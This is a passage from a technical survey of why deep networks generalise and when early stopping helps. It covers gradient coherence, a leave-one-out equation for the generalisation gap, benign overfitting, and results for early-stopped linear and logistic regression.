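*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind by Zielinski, Chatterjee and others as the first large-scale confirmation of the hypothesis. That work does show that memorising noise depends on weak directions, but on real images the median removed only about four points of the 47-point gap. Either groups of 256 images let most of the weak directions through, or much of the gap on real images has another cause.

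*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) offers more indirect support. It studies training in which the sharpness hovers around 2/η, where some groups of examples gain an advantage over others. Outlying examples had this advantage when they were displaced in a common direction, but it collapsed when they were displaced just as far in random directions. Agreement between gradients, and not only their size, therefore seems to determine which examples shape this phase of training. The experiment does not measure the generalisation gap.

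### What this implies for early stopping

On the coherence account, early stopping works because training uses the strong directions first. Suppose 100 examples share a gradient direction, one mislabelled example has its own, and all 101 gradients have length 1. At first, the 100 shared gradients add up to 100 times the mislabelled example's gradient. Once the network has fitted the 100 examples, their gradients might shrink to 0.001 each, and the mislabelled example's gradient is then ten times as large as their sum. Chatterjee and Zielinski make the general point that as the network fits most of its examples, fewer and fewer of them dominate the average gradient, and the model becomes less stable. Stopping early keeps most of the benefit of the strong directions and avoids many of the steps along weak ones.

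The same mechanism would explain a pattern in the predictions for mislabelled examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracked these predictions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a recurrent network trained to classify news articles. The smoothed predictions moved first towards the true label and later towards the wrong label given in training. Other examples of the true class could have caused the first movement, and the mislabelled example's own gradient could have caused the second.

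Stability bounds lead to a related account, in which training longer lowers the training loss but loosens the limit on the gap. Lei, Jin and Ying, in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, balance the two for networks with one hidden layer. Let τ be the step size times the number of steps, and ℓ the lowest test loss that any such network could reach. If a network at a moderate distance from the starting weights reaches ℓ, then after time τ the test loss exceeds ℓ by at most about

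$$\frac{\tau\,\ell}{n}+\frac{1}{\tau}$$

ignoring constants. With 10,000 examples and ℓ = 0.1, this is about 0.1 at τ = 10 and again at τ = 10,000, and it is lowest, at 0.006, near τ = 316. If the data are noiseless and ℓ = 0, the first term vanishes and the bound gives no reason to stop early, at least up to τ of order *n*, where the theorem ends. But the theorem also requires a number of hidden units of order τ³, or about 30 million at τ = 316.

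Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, turned a related idea into a practical stopping rule. Comparing the gradients of all pairs of examples takes too much memory on large data sets, so they measured how closely each example's negative gradient points in the direction of the current weights, using only the last layer. They decided when to stop based on the average of these measurements, which they reduced when a few unusual examples dominated. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, and ImageNet, the rule matched or beat most rules based on a validation set. Part of its success may come from needing no validation set, which lets the network train on the images that other rules hold back. The rule also measures agreement between gradients and weights, not between examples, so it tests the coherence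 theory only indirectly.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment is harder to fit into this account of early stopping, since their large convolutional networks classified new images of cats and dogs best after fitting every random label. The result also held for other training recipes, and when the randomly labelled images were of cats and dogs. Their simpler model, which predicts by measuring how similar an input is to each training example, suggests how late, weak training steps can be harmless. Its similarity measure has two parts. One is linear and learns the rule that most labels follow. The other acts almost like a separate feature for each training example, so the model can use it to fit a random label with little effect on its other predictions. Whether fitting the noise eventually harms predictions depends on the balance between the two parts. Chatterjee and Zielinski allow for something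 similar when they write that the gradients of mislabelled examples are not strong enough to "interfere" with those of correctly labelled ones.

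## An equation for how the gap builds up during training

Stability bounds give an upper limit on the generalisation gap, but for real networks this limit is usually too high to show how the gap develops. Yang and Chaudhari derived an equation for how fast the gap grows at each moment of training. With this equation, one can ask precisely whether the final gap depends only on the end of training or also includes contributions from early steps.

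### What a single step adds

Part of the equation goes back to Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*. One full-batch step of size η along the average training gradient *g* lowers the training loss by about η‖*g*‖². It lowers the test loss by about η *g*·*g*_test, where *g*_test is the average gradient on the test examples. Suppose the weights do not yet depend on the training examples. Then *g* and *g*_test are two independent estimates of the same true gradient, but the training loss also benefits from the accidents in its own sample. Averaged over training sets of *n* examples, the step widens the gap by

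$$\eta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, and its trace, tr Σ, is the average squared distance between an example's gradient and the mean gradient. With tr Σ = 100, a step size of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, a step adds 0.0002 to the gap.

The formula assumes that the weights are independent of the training data. *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* points out that this stops being true as soon as training reuses an example, and practical training goes through the data many times. Roberts acknowledges the problem and adds a term for the difference between the average gradients on training and test data. This difference grows as the network overfits, but Roberts does not explain how it develops.

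Roberts also compared two full-batch steps with two SGD steps that each use a different half of the data. On average, the SGD steps include an extra push towards weights with a smaller tr Σ, where the next step would widen the gap less. This agrees with the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, who matched SGD with full-batch training only after adding a penalty on the gradient. Roberts's paper reports no experiments.

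### Leaving one example out

Yang and Chaudhari deal with reused data by comparing training runs, as stability theory does. Let ℓ_i(*w*) be the loss on example *i*, *L*(*w*) the average loss on all *n* training examples, and *L*₋ᵢ(*w*) the average loss on all of them except *i*. One run of gradient flow, *w*(*t*), trains on the full set. For each *i*, another run, *w*₋ᵢ(*t*), starts from the same weights and trains without example *i*. The leave-one-out loss difference is

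$$\Delta(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_i\big(w_{-i}(t)\big)-\ell_i\big(w(t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is a test loss because that run never saw example *i*, and the second, averaged over *i*, is the training loss. The test loss is for models trained on *n* − 1 examples instead of *n*, so on average over training sets, Δ equals the gap plus the amount by which the *n*th example lowers the test loss.

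The mismatch between Δ and the true gap matters when there are few examples. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy data, each example has a feature of its own and all examples share one other feature. After training on *n* examples, the converged model's test loss is 1/(2(*n* + 1)²). With four examples, Δ ends at 0.031 and the true gap at 0.020. With a hundred, they differ by 2%.

Yang and Chaudhari prove that, on average, Δ lies between the gaps for *n* and *n* − 1 examples if an extra example never raises the expected test loss and never lowers the expected training loss. These conditions hold for least-norm linear regression without label noise. Yang and Chaudhari note that with noise, the test loss is sure to fall with more data only once the examples outnumber the parameters. An overparameterised model trained on noisy labels can get worse with one more example, in which case Δ is smaller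 than the gap.

### Contraction and perturbation

To find how Δ changes, consider one omitted example. Define *h_i*(*w*) = ∇ℓ_i(*w*)·∇*L*₋ᵢ(*w*), which is how fast training on the other examples would lower the loss on example *i* if the weights were *w*. The loss of the run without example *i* falls at the rate *h_i*(*w*₋ᵢ). The loss of the full run falls at the rate ∇ℓ_i(*w*)·∇*L*(*w*). Subtracting the two, and adding and removing *h_i*(*w*), gives

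$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}=-\big[h_i(w_{-i})-h_i(w)\big]+\nabla\ell_i(w)\cdot\big(\nabla L(w)-\nabla L_{-i}(w)\big)$$

where Δᵢ is the difference for example *i* alone. Averaging over all the examples turns this into

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-c(t)\,\Delta(t)+\epsilon(t),\qquad \epsilon(t)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(t)}{n-1}$$

The perturbation factor ε, which is never negative, measures how much the two runs separate at this moment because one uses an example the other lacks. It is almost the same as Roberts's term, but it needs no assumption about reused data, because Σ is now the covariance over the training set at the current weights.

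The contraction factor *c* is the average of the first bracket divided by Δ. It measures how quickly training on the remaining examples reduces the difference between the runs. The run that missed an example usually has a larger loss on it, so there is more loss for the other examples to reduce. If training on them helps a lot with the missed example, its loss falls faster in this run and *c* is positive. The gap grows when ε is greater than *c*Δ and shrinks when it is smaller.

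On the toy data we can calculate everything exactly. These are the values for the "real" set of four examples, trained by gradient flow from zero weights.

| Time | Δ | ε (widens the gap) | *c*Δ (narrows it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The two effects balance at about *t* = 0.73, where Δ peaks at 0.062. After that, the common feature narrows the gap for the omitted examples faster than the four private features widen it, and Δ falls by half. The "random" set has no common feature, and the gradients of different examples are orthogonal, so training on three examples has no effect on the fourth. There, *c* is zero throughout and Δ rises to 0.5.

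The equation also gives coherence, the agreement between the examples' gradients, a larger role than it has in Chatterjee and Zielinski's stability bound. In terms of their measure α, the training loss falls at the rate ‖*g*‖² and tr Σ is (1 − α)/α times as large. For each unit by which the training loss falls, ε therefore adds

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\,(n-1)}\approx\frac{1}{n\alpha}$$

to the gap, where the approximation holds for small α. If *n*α, roughly the number of examples that a typical example helps in one step, is 1, the whole fall in training loss goes into the gap, unless contraction removes some of it. If it is 40, only a fortieth does. In the stability bound, by contrast, realistic values of α make almost no difference. On the toy data the exact expression gives 0.2 for the real set and 1 for the random one. Since the training loss falls by 0.5 on both, ε adds 0.1 and 0.5 in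 total, and on the real set contraction then removes about two thirds of the 0.1.

### Whether the end of training forgets the beginning

The solution of the equation, when all the runs start from the same weights, is

$$\Delta(t)=\int_0^t \epsilon(u)\,\exp\!\Big(-\int_u^t c(v)\,dv\Big)\,du$$

Each moment *u* contributes ε(*u*), and the exponential gives the share of it that remains at time *t*. If *c* stays at 0.1, 37% is left after 10 units of time and less than 1% after 50. Some information-theoretic bounds sum tr Σ along the path without this decay. Yang and Chaudhari point out that their formula is tighter because it accounts for contraction.

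The argument from early stopping depends on the total of *c* over the rest of training. If this total is infinite, every early contribution to the gap eventually disappears, and the gap of the converged model depends only on the late phase. If it is finite, some of each early contribution remains however long training lasts. On the real toy set, the total from the start is about 1.46, so about 23% of the first contribution remains permanently.

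Yang and Chaudhari worked out both factors for linear regression with random inputs and noisy labels, in the limit of a large data set. The outcome depends on γ, the ratio of parameters to examples.

| Parameters | *c* late in training | ε late in training | Early contributions | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than examples (γ < 1) | tends to a positive constant | tends to a positive constant | vanish exponentially | tends to a constant |
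| As many as examples (γ = 1) | shrinks like 1/*t* | shrinks like 1/√*t* | fade slowly | grows like √*t* |
| More than examples (γ > 1) | vanishes exponentially | vanishes exponentially | partly persist | tends to a constant |

For γ < 1 and noise variance σ², the limits are *c* = 2(1 − γ)²/(2 − γ) and ε = σ²γ(1 − γ). With half as many parameters as examples and σ² = 1, *c* tends to 1/3 and ε to 1/4, so Δ settles at (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, where the two effects cancel. Standard least-squares formulas give the same gap, with a training loss of ½(1 − γ) = 0.25 and a test loss of ½/(1 − γ) = 1. At *c* = 1/3, a contribution to the gap halves about every two units of time, so the first steps of a long run have almost no effect on the final gap.

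When there are fewer parameters than examples, the loss has a single minimum and every run converges to it, so the end point fully explains a converged model's gap. A model stopped after one or two units of time still reflects much of its early training, so its gap also depends on the path it took.

With as many parameters as examples, the total of *c* grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of the time. Early contributions to the gap fade, but new ones arrive faster than the weakening contraction can remove them, so the gap also grows without limit. This is the linear version of the well-known peak in test error for models that can only just fit their data.

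Modern networks more often resemble the overparameterised case, in which the beginning of training permanently affects the gap. This is consistent with explanations based on the final solution. For a linear model that starts from zero weights, the least-norm solution and the history of ε and *c* describe the same gap at convergence, but only the history also gives the gap at every earlier moment.

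The gap can fall to zero even when the model has more parameters than examples. Yang and Chaudhari show this with a training set of two distinct inputs, at right angles to each other, each repeated *n*/2 times. In this case *c* stays at (*n* − 2)/(2(*n* − 1)), close to ½, because the training set still contains copies of any omitted example. The gap rises and then falls exponentially to zero. With 100 examples and labels of 1 and −1, a bound based on the norm of the converged weights still allows a gap of 0.2.

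For general networks, Yang and Chaudhari show that *c* depends, to a first approximation, on the curvature of the loss in the directions in which the two runs differ. In a fully connected network trained on 1,000 images of two MNIST digits, an approximation of this kind was positive for most of training and close to the true *c*. They also proved a result for a simplified two-class model of attention, the mechanism transformer networks use to weight each piece of the input. In this model, a fraction π of each input indicates the class and the rest is background. With fixed, uniform attention, the rate π² governs ε, Δ and *c*, so with π = 0.1 the gap takes about 100 units of time to shrink by a factor of *e*. Trainable attention speeds up the decay of ε and Δ and, as long as Δ stays positive, strengthens the contraction.

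### The effective Gram matrix

The equation describes how the gap develops but does not explain why it is larger for some data sets. To explain this, Yang and Chaudhari follow the residual, which has one entry for each training example. Each entry is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on that example, divided by √*n*. Under squared loss, the derivative is the prediction error, so if the model starts by predicting zero everywhere, the initial residual *r*(0) is the list of labels with their signs reversed, divided by √*n*.

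Along a given run, the later residuals are linear functions of *r*(0), and ε is a quadratic function of the current residual. Substituting both into the integral gives

$$\Delta(t)=r(0)^{\top}K(t)\,r(0)$$

The effective Gram matrix *K* is the limit of *K*(*t*) at the end of training. A Gram matrix contains the inner products of a set of vectors, which here are built from the network's gradients. Each eigenvector of *K* is a pattern of labels across the training set, and its eigenvalue is how much learning that pattern adds to the gap.

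On the random toy set, *K* is half the identity matrix, so every pattern of labels gives the same final Δ. On the real toy set, where all four labels are 1, the final Δ is 0.031. If two of those labels were changed to −1, the common feature would not help, and the final Δ would be 0.78. The inputs and the model are the same in both cases, so the whole increase comes from the poorer match between the labels and the structure of the data.

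In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, 98% of the initial residual lay in directions with small eigenvalues. With random labels, a larger part lay in directions with large eigenvalues, which add more to the gap. Yang and Chaudhari also computed the matrix for the remainder of training from successively later starting points, and found that the remaining residual moved towards directions with large eigenvalues. The network had first fitted the patterns that add little to the gap, so each further reduction in training loss added more to it. Chatterjee and Zielinski give a similar explanation of why early stopping works.

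### How close the estimates come

Yang and Chaudhari tested the equation on two-class versions of MNIST (even against odd digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes), using full-batch gradient descent. In most tests they left out ten images at a time instead of one and trained about a hundred extra copies of the network. The table compares the measured gap with Δ, with the integral computed from the measured *c* and ε, and with the estimate from the Gram matrix.

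| Network and data | Examples | True gap | Δ | From *c* and ε | From the Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 50,000 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2,000 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, random labels | 2,000 | 1.372 | 1.441 | 1.532 | 0.501 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.825 | 0.695 |
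| Small residual network, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Δ approximates the gap well in every row. The estimates reproduce the most important contrast, between real and random labels, but the Gram matrix estimate is only about a third of the true gap for random labels. The matrix's average eigenvalue was 3.3 for real labels and 5.1 for random ones, so the labels' position among the eigenvectors must also account for much of the difference.

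Yang and Chaudhari also compare their estimates of test loss with the true values. The estimate is 0.052 against a true loss of 0.045 for the network trained on 50,000 MNIST images, and 0.529 against 0.546 for the vision transformer. The transformer's estimate is close mostly because it includes the training loss of 0.512, which they measured directly. The theory supplies only the remaining 0.017, while the true gap is 0.036.

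The two modern architectures had also barely begun to overfit. Both were still far from fitting their data, with a training loss of about 0.51 compared with 0.69 for guessing between two classes, and they misclassified about 28% of new images. These rows test the equation on networks stopped early. The tests near convergence used fully connected networks, mostly with 2,000 examples.

A more serious limit is that the definition of *c* contains Δ, so nobody can calculate *c* without first training the extra copies and measuring the quantity that the equation is meant to predict. The close agreement between Δ and the estimates from *c* and ε therefore shows mainly that the numerical integration works. Similarly, *K* depends on the whole run and is known only once training is over. Yang and Chaudhari accept that anyone who only wanted to predict the gap could use cross-validation, and they present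 the theory as a way to find out which properties of data, architecture and training matter. For that purpose, the more informative results are those on how *c* and ε behave in models simple enough to solve.

### Charging the gap to individual steps

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Trajectories are Generalization Indicators*, avoid the extra copies. They start from the identity that the gap after training equals the gap before training plus, summed over every step, the change in test loss minus the change in training loss. The gap before training is zero on average, so on average the whole final gap comes from the steps. If a step lowers the training loss by 0.010 and the test loss by 0.007, it adds 0.003 to the gap.

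The test loss is unknown during training, so Fu and colleagues bound each step's contribution using the training gradients. For small step sizes, the average gap is at most about

$$\frac{2C}{\sqrt n}\sum_t(\text{fall in training loss at step }t)\,\sqrt{1+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t}{\|g_t\|^2}}$$

where *C* combines two factors that depend on how varied the training set is and how well it represents the source of the data. The square root containing Σ equals 1/√α, so a unit of fall in training loss adds at most 2*C*/√(*n*α) to the gap. With *C* = 1, that is 0.32 if *n*α is 40 and 2 if it is 1. The corresponding figures from the gap equation, before contraction, are 0.025 and 1. Both accounts make the cost of a step depend on the same quantity, but the bound is much looser when many examples agree.

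In a toy classification problem with 100 training examples, the true gap was 1.49. Fu and colleagues' bound was 3.62, modestly tighter than the 4.04 given by the stability bound of Hardt, Recht and Singer. The sum over steps was more useful for following trends. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and left out the factor *C*, the sum rose and fell with the measured gap after the early stage of training. It also increased with the share of wrong labels, but it followed the effect of the step size only while the step size was small.

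The amount that each unit of fall in training loss added to the bound rose slowly at first and then surged, as one would expect if early stopping avoids the part of training where this amount is largest. The bound's main assumption is also more plausible before the surge. It assumes that the gradient of the true expected loss is never more than a fixed multiple of the training gradient. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, Fu and colleagues found that the ratio of the two gradients stayed near 1 until the training loss became small, and then climbed. Near a stationary point, the training gradient almost vanishes but the test gradient does not, so no moderate multiple is enough and they need a version of the theorem with a weaker assumption.

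## Early stopping against convergence in linear and logistic regression

The gap equation describes how far the training and test losses diverge, but a model with a small gap can still predict badly. For linear models, theorists can analyse the training path precisely enough to compare a stopped model's predictions with the converged model's.

### How gradient flow fits a linear model

Under squared loss, the curvature of a linear model's training loss does not depend on the weights. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian the loss is a parabola with some curvature λ, and its lowest point is at the least-squares value *ŵ*. Under gradient flow, the component *w* of the weights in that direction follows

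$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\lambda\,(w-\hat w),\qquad\text{so from a zero start}\qquad w(t)=\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)\hat w$$

The bracket is the fraction of the direction that training has fitted by time *t*. If λ = 1, the fraction is 63% at *t* = 1 and 99.3% at *t* = 5. If λ = 0.01, it is 4.9% at *t* = 5 and reaches 63% only at *t* = 100. The curvature is large in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, so gradient flow fits those strong directions first and the weak ones much later.

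This order helps if the signal lies in the strong directions. Suppose each label is a linear function of the input plus independent noise with variance σ², and let θ be the true weight in a given direction. With *n* examples, the least-squares value varies around θ with variance σ²/(*n*λ). Now keep the training inputs fixed and test the model on fresh labels for the same inputs. The excess risk is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible model. On average, each direction adds to it

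$$\lambda\theta^2 e^{-2\lambda t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2$$

The first term is the signal the model has not yet learned, which falls with time, and the second is the noise it has fitted, which rises. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derives the corresponding formula for the error in the weights.

This example has one strong direction with λ = 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100 weak directions with λ = 0.01 and no signal. The ratio σ²/*n* is 0.01, for example with 101 training examples and a noise variance of 1.01. The table gives average squared errors, without the factor of ½ in the squared loss.

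| Time | Training error | Test error | Excess risk | Degrees of freedom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.117 | 1.149 | 0.139 | 1.6 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.905 | 1.022 | 0.012 | 5.9 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 1.175 | 0.165 | 40.3 | 0.807 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 1.768 | 0.758 | 87.5 | 1.749 |
| Convergence | 0 | 2.020 | 1.010 | 101 | 2.020 |

At *t* = 5, the model has learned almost all of the signal and fitted about 5% of the noise in each weak direction. Its excess risk is about 0.012, close to the minimum of 0.011 at about *t* = 3.7. By convergence it has also fitted all the noise in the 100 weak directions, and its excess risk is 1.01, slightly higher than that of an untrained model that always predicts zero.

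The degrees of freedom measure how strongly each training label pulls the model's prediction for its own example. For gradient flow they are the sum of the fitted fractions over all directions. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, review a classical theorem of Bradley Efron, which holds for any fitting method when the inputs are fixed:

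$$\text{gap}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\times\text{degrees of freedom}$$

In the example, the gap is 0.02 times the degrees of freedom. The fitted fractions never fall during training, so with fixed inputs this model's gap never shrinks. The model at *t* = 1 has a smaller gap than the model at *t* = 5, but more than ten times the excess risk.

This clearly supports the argument from early stopping, since the converged model is useless and the good model is far from any stationary point. However, the comparison is unfair to convergence because the inputs are fixed. Patil, Du and Tibshirani point out that, in this setting, every interpolating model has exactly *n* degrees of freedom and an excess risk of σ², however smoothly or wildly it behaves between the training inputs. A converged model that interpolates noisy labels can do well only on inputs it has not seen.

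### Benign overfitting

Fitting the noise in a model's training data can add little to its error on new inputs. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the least-norm interpolating model predicts nearly as well as the best linear model.

Suppose that inputs have one strong direction and *p* weak ones, with variance *v* along each weak direction. The weak part of an input has a squared length of about *pv*, but the inner product of two different inputs' weak parts is typically only about *v*√*p*. To absorb an error ξ in one training label, the model can add ξ/(*pv*) times that example's weak part to its weights. This changes the prediction for that example by ξ, but the prediction for a new input by only about ξ/√*p*. The corrections for *n* examples together add a variance of about

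$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{p}$$

to the predictions on new inputs. With 100 examples and 10,000 weak directions this is 1% of the noise variance, and estimating the strong direction costs about another 1%. The worked example had only 100 weak directions for 101 examples, so there was no room to hide the noise in this way.

The general theorem covers any pattern of variances. Order the variances of the inputs along their principal directions as λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let *k*\* be the smallest number of leading directions such that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times *n* times the largest of them. The noise then adds to the excess risk, up to constant factors,

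$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

Here *R* is the square of the sum of the remaining variances, divided by the sum of their squares. It is an effective number of weak directions and equals *p* when they all have the same variance. Overfitting is benign if, as *n* grows, *k*\*/*n* and *n*/*R* tend to zero and the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance grows more slowly than *n*. The last condition matters because the weak directions also absorb some of the signal.

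These conditions are restrictive for a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the *k*th variance is proportional to *k*^(−α) ln^(−β)(*k* + 1), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Variances that fall like 1/*k*² are too concentrated in a few directions. Many more distributions qualify when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. An equal amount of variance in every direction is then enough, provided it is small but not exponentially small.

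Benign overfitting supports explanations based on the final solution for the model's test error, but not for the size of the generalisation gap (test error minus training error). With 100 examples, 10,000 weak directions and σ² = 1, the converged model has a test error of about 1.02 and a training error of zero, so its gap is about 1.02. A model that fitted only the strong direction would have about the same test error, but a gap of about 0.02.

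Benign overfitting also leaves open whether some earlier model on the path is better still, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note. They answer this question exactly for their simpler model, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. Let ε be the fraction of random labels, μ₁² the strength of the linear part of the similarity measure, or kernel, and μ₊² the strength of the part that can fit individual labels. Starting from zero or small random coefficients, stopping early lowers the test error if and only if

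$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_+}>\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}$$

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and about 0.44 when half are, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. It does not depend on the number of examples per input dimension. A kernel exactly at the threshold does best at convergence, and no stopped model with any other kernel in the family matches it. Where early stopping does help, the gain can be small. For one kernel they examined in detail, the reductions in test error marked on their chart range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

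### Weaker conditions for stopped models

If we may choose any model on the training path, weaker assumptions about the data are enough for good predictions. In *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) call a data distribution and a training algorithm compatible if there is a range of stopping times over which the excess risk tends to zero as the number of examples grows. They require a range because a noisy validation set cannot locate the single best stopping time exactly.

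In Xu and colleagues' setting, every benign problem is also compatible, but some compatible problems are not benign. Benign overfitting requires *k*\* to become negligible compared with *n*, and the effective number of weak directions to become much larger than *n*. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, compatibility requires only that *k*\* stays below a fixed multiple of *n*. Variances that fall like 1/*k*² or any higher power of 1/*k* meet this condition. The time *t* (the step size times the number of steps) must then grow with *n*, but more slowly than *n*. This is long enough to fit the strong directions but too short to fit much noise in the weak ones.

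They simulated linear regression with 100 examples and 1,000 dimensions, averaging over 1,000 trials.

| Variance in direction *i* | Benign in infinitely many dimensions? | Excess risk, best stopped model | Excess risk, converged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*i*² | no | 0.214 | 43.5 |
| 1/*i*³ | no | 0.077 | 10.4 |
| 1/(*i* log²(*i* + 1)) | yes | 0.298 | 82.4 |
| 1/(*i* log³(*i* + 1)) | yes | 0.187 | 38.1 |

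The last two rows show that the word "benign" can mislead. It describes a limit, and convergence to that limit can be so slow that the limit is a poor guide to results with 100 examples. The simulation picks the best stopped model in hindsight, so by definition that model cannot be worse than the last one on the path. Only the size of the difference is informative, and here the converged model's excess risk is at least 130 times as large.

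Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on MNIST with 20% label noise. Its test error was 2.88% at the best point of training and 19.9% at the end. The large networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained with the same share of noisy labels did not deteriorate in this way, so the linear results are not enough to predict how a given network will behave.

### Logistic regression

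In logistic regression, early stopping can determine whether the test loss is finite or infinite. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, assume Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model. For some true weight vector *w*\*, an input *x* has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*\*·*x*)). They focus on problems with constant label noise and at least as many dimensions as examples. The training set is then linearly separable, although the underlying distribution is not.

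They prove that, for every problem of this kind, some stopping time gives a test loss that approaches the best possible value as the number of examples *n* grows. The predicted probabilities also approach the true ones, so the model becomes calibrated. If *w*\* has finite length and the variances of the inputs fall like 1/*i*², their bound on the excess loss shrinks roughly like *n*^(−2/3), so a thousand times as many examples cut the bound about a hundredfold.

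Suppose training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of the true weights *w*\*. One step earlier, the distance between the model's weights and *w*\* was still no more than the length of *w*\*. The proof then uses standard arguments that a model with low training loss and moderately sized weights generalises.

At convergence the weights have infinite length and point in the maximum-margin direction, so the model gives every new input a probability of 0 or 1. If the true probability of the label +1 is 0.8 and the model predicts 1, the squared error of the probability is 0.04, and the loss is infinite whenever the label is −1, which happens one time in five. Wu and colleagues prove that the test loss tends to infinity for every overparameterised problem in their setting, and that the calibration error, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, stays above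 a positive constant. Since the training loss tends to zero, the gap between test and training loss tends to infinity.

Overconfidence need not harm a model's yes-or-no decisions, so Wu and colleagues also compare error rates. They show that, with high probability, every model that classifies all the training examples correctly has an error rate that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times

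$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

Halving this lower limit requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. An interpolating model therefore needs exponentially many examples to come within a small distance of the best error rate, while an early-stopped model needs only polynomially many under weak conditions.

The theorem holds for a narrower class of problems than the result on loss. The signal must lie in a small number of the inputs' principal directions, and the number of dimensions must be about *n* ln *n*. In Bartlett and colleagues' linear regression problems, fitting noise does little harm to predictions only when the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples, and *n* ln *n* is larger than *n* by just the slowly growing factor ln *n*. Other theorists have proved that maximum-margin classifiers can overfit benignly in some high-dimensional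 problems, and Wu and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict this. They conjecture that the maximum-margin model's excess error rate may not fall at all, especially when the variances shrink quickly.

*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) removes the condition on the signal for a related problem. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, and a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random, so the logistic model is no longer exactly right. With about *n* ln *n* dimensions, interpolating models still have an excess error rate of at least order 1/ln *n*. When the variances fall smoothly and quickly, gradient descent stopped at the right time achieves, up to a constant, the best rate that any classifier can guarantee over such problems. If the variances fall like 1/*i*², that rate is *n*^(−2/3). In a simulation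 with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error rate first fell and then rose as training approached interpolation.

These results require label noise. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier theorems for data drawn from a linearly separable distribution show no benefit from early stopping.

### Finding the right moment to stop

Both stopping rules use quantities that nobody training a model knows. Wu and colleagues stop by comparing the training loss with the loss of the true weights *w*\*, or of their most important components, and Buna and colleagues stop when the weights become four times as long as the true ones. Wu and colleagues say that their stopped model is not a practical algorithm and interpret the theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time.

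Held-out data can often replace this knowledge. In *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) study leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each example after training it on all the others. They prove that in linear regression, with the number of dimensions proportional to the number of examples, this estimate tracks the true test error along the whole path of gradient descent. Stopping where the estimate is lowest gives a test error that matches the error at the ideal stopping time. Generalised cross-validation, a formula that takes less computation and corrects the training error for the degrees of freedom, fails even when the data follow a linear model exactly. With more dimensions than examples, its estimate grows without limit as training continues, while the true error stays finite.

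This dependence on the truth is less of a problem for explaining generalisation than for a practical method. The theorems show that the gradient descent path contains a good model, and that in these noisy problems it is not the final one.

### Early stopping as a hidden penalty

A defender of end-point explanations can answer that a stopped model is also an end point, but of a different problem. Ridge regression adds a penalty of μ times the squared length of the weights to the squared loss, where μ is a constant. In a direction of curvature λ, its solution reaches the fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the least-squares value, and gradient flow stopped at time *t* reaches 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The two fractions are similar if μ = 1/*t*, since both are close to 1 when λ*t* is large and close to λ*t* when it is small. For gradient descent with *T* steps of size η, the matching penalty is 1/(η*T*).

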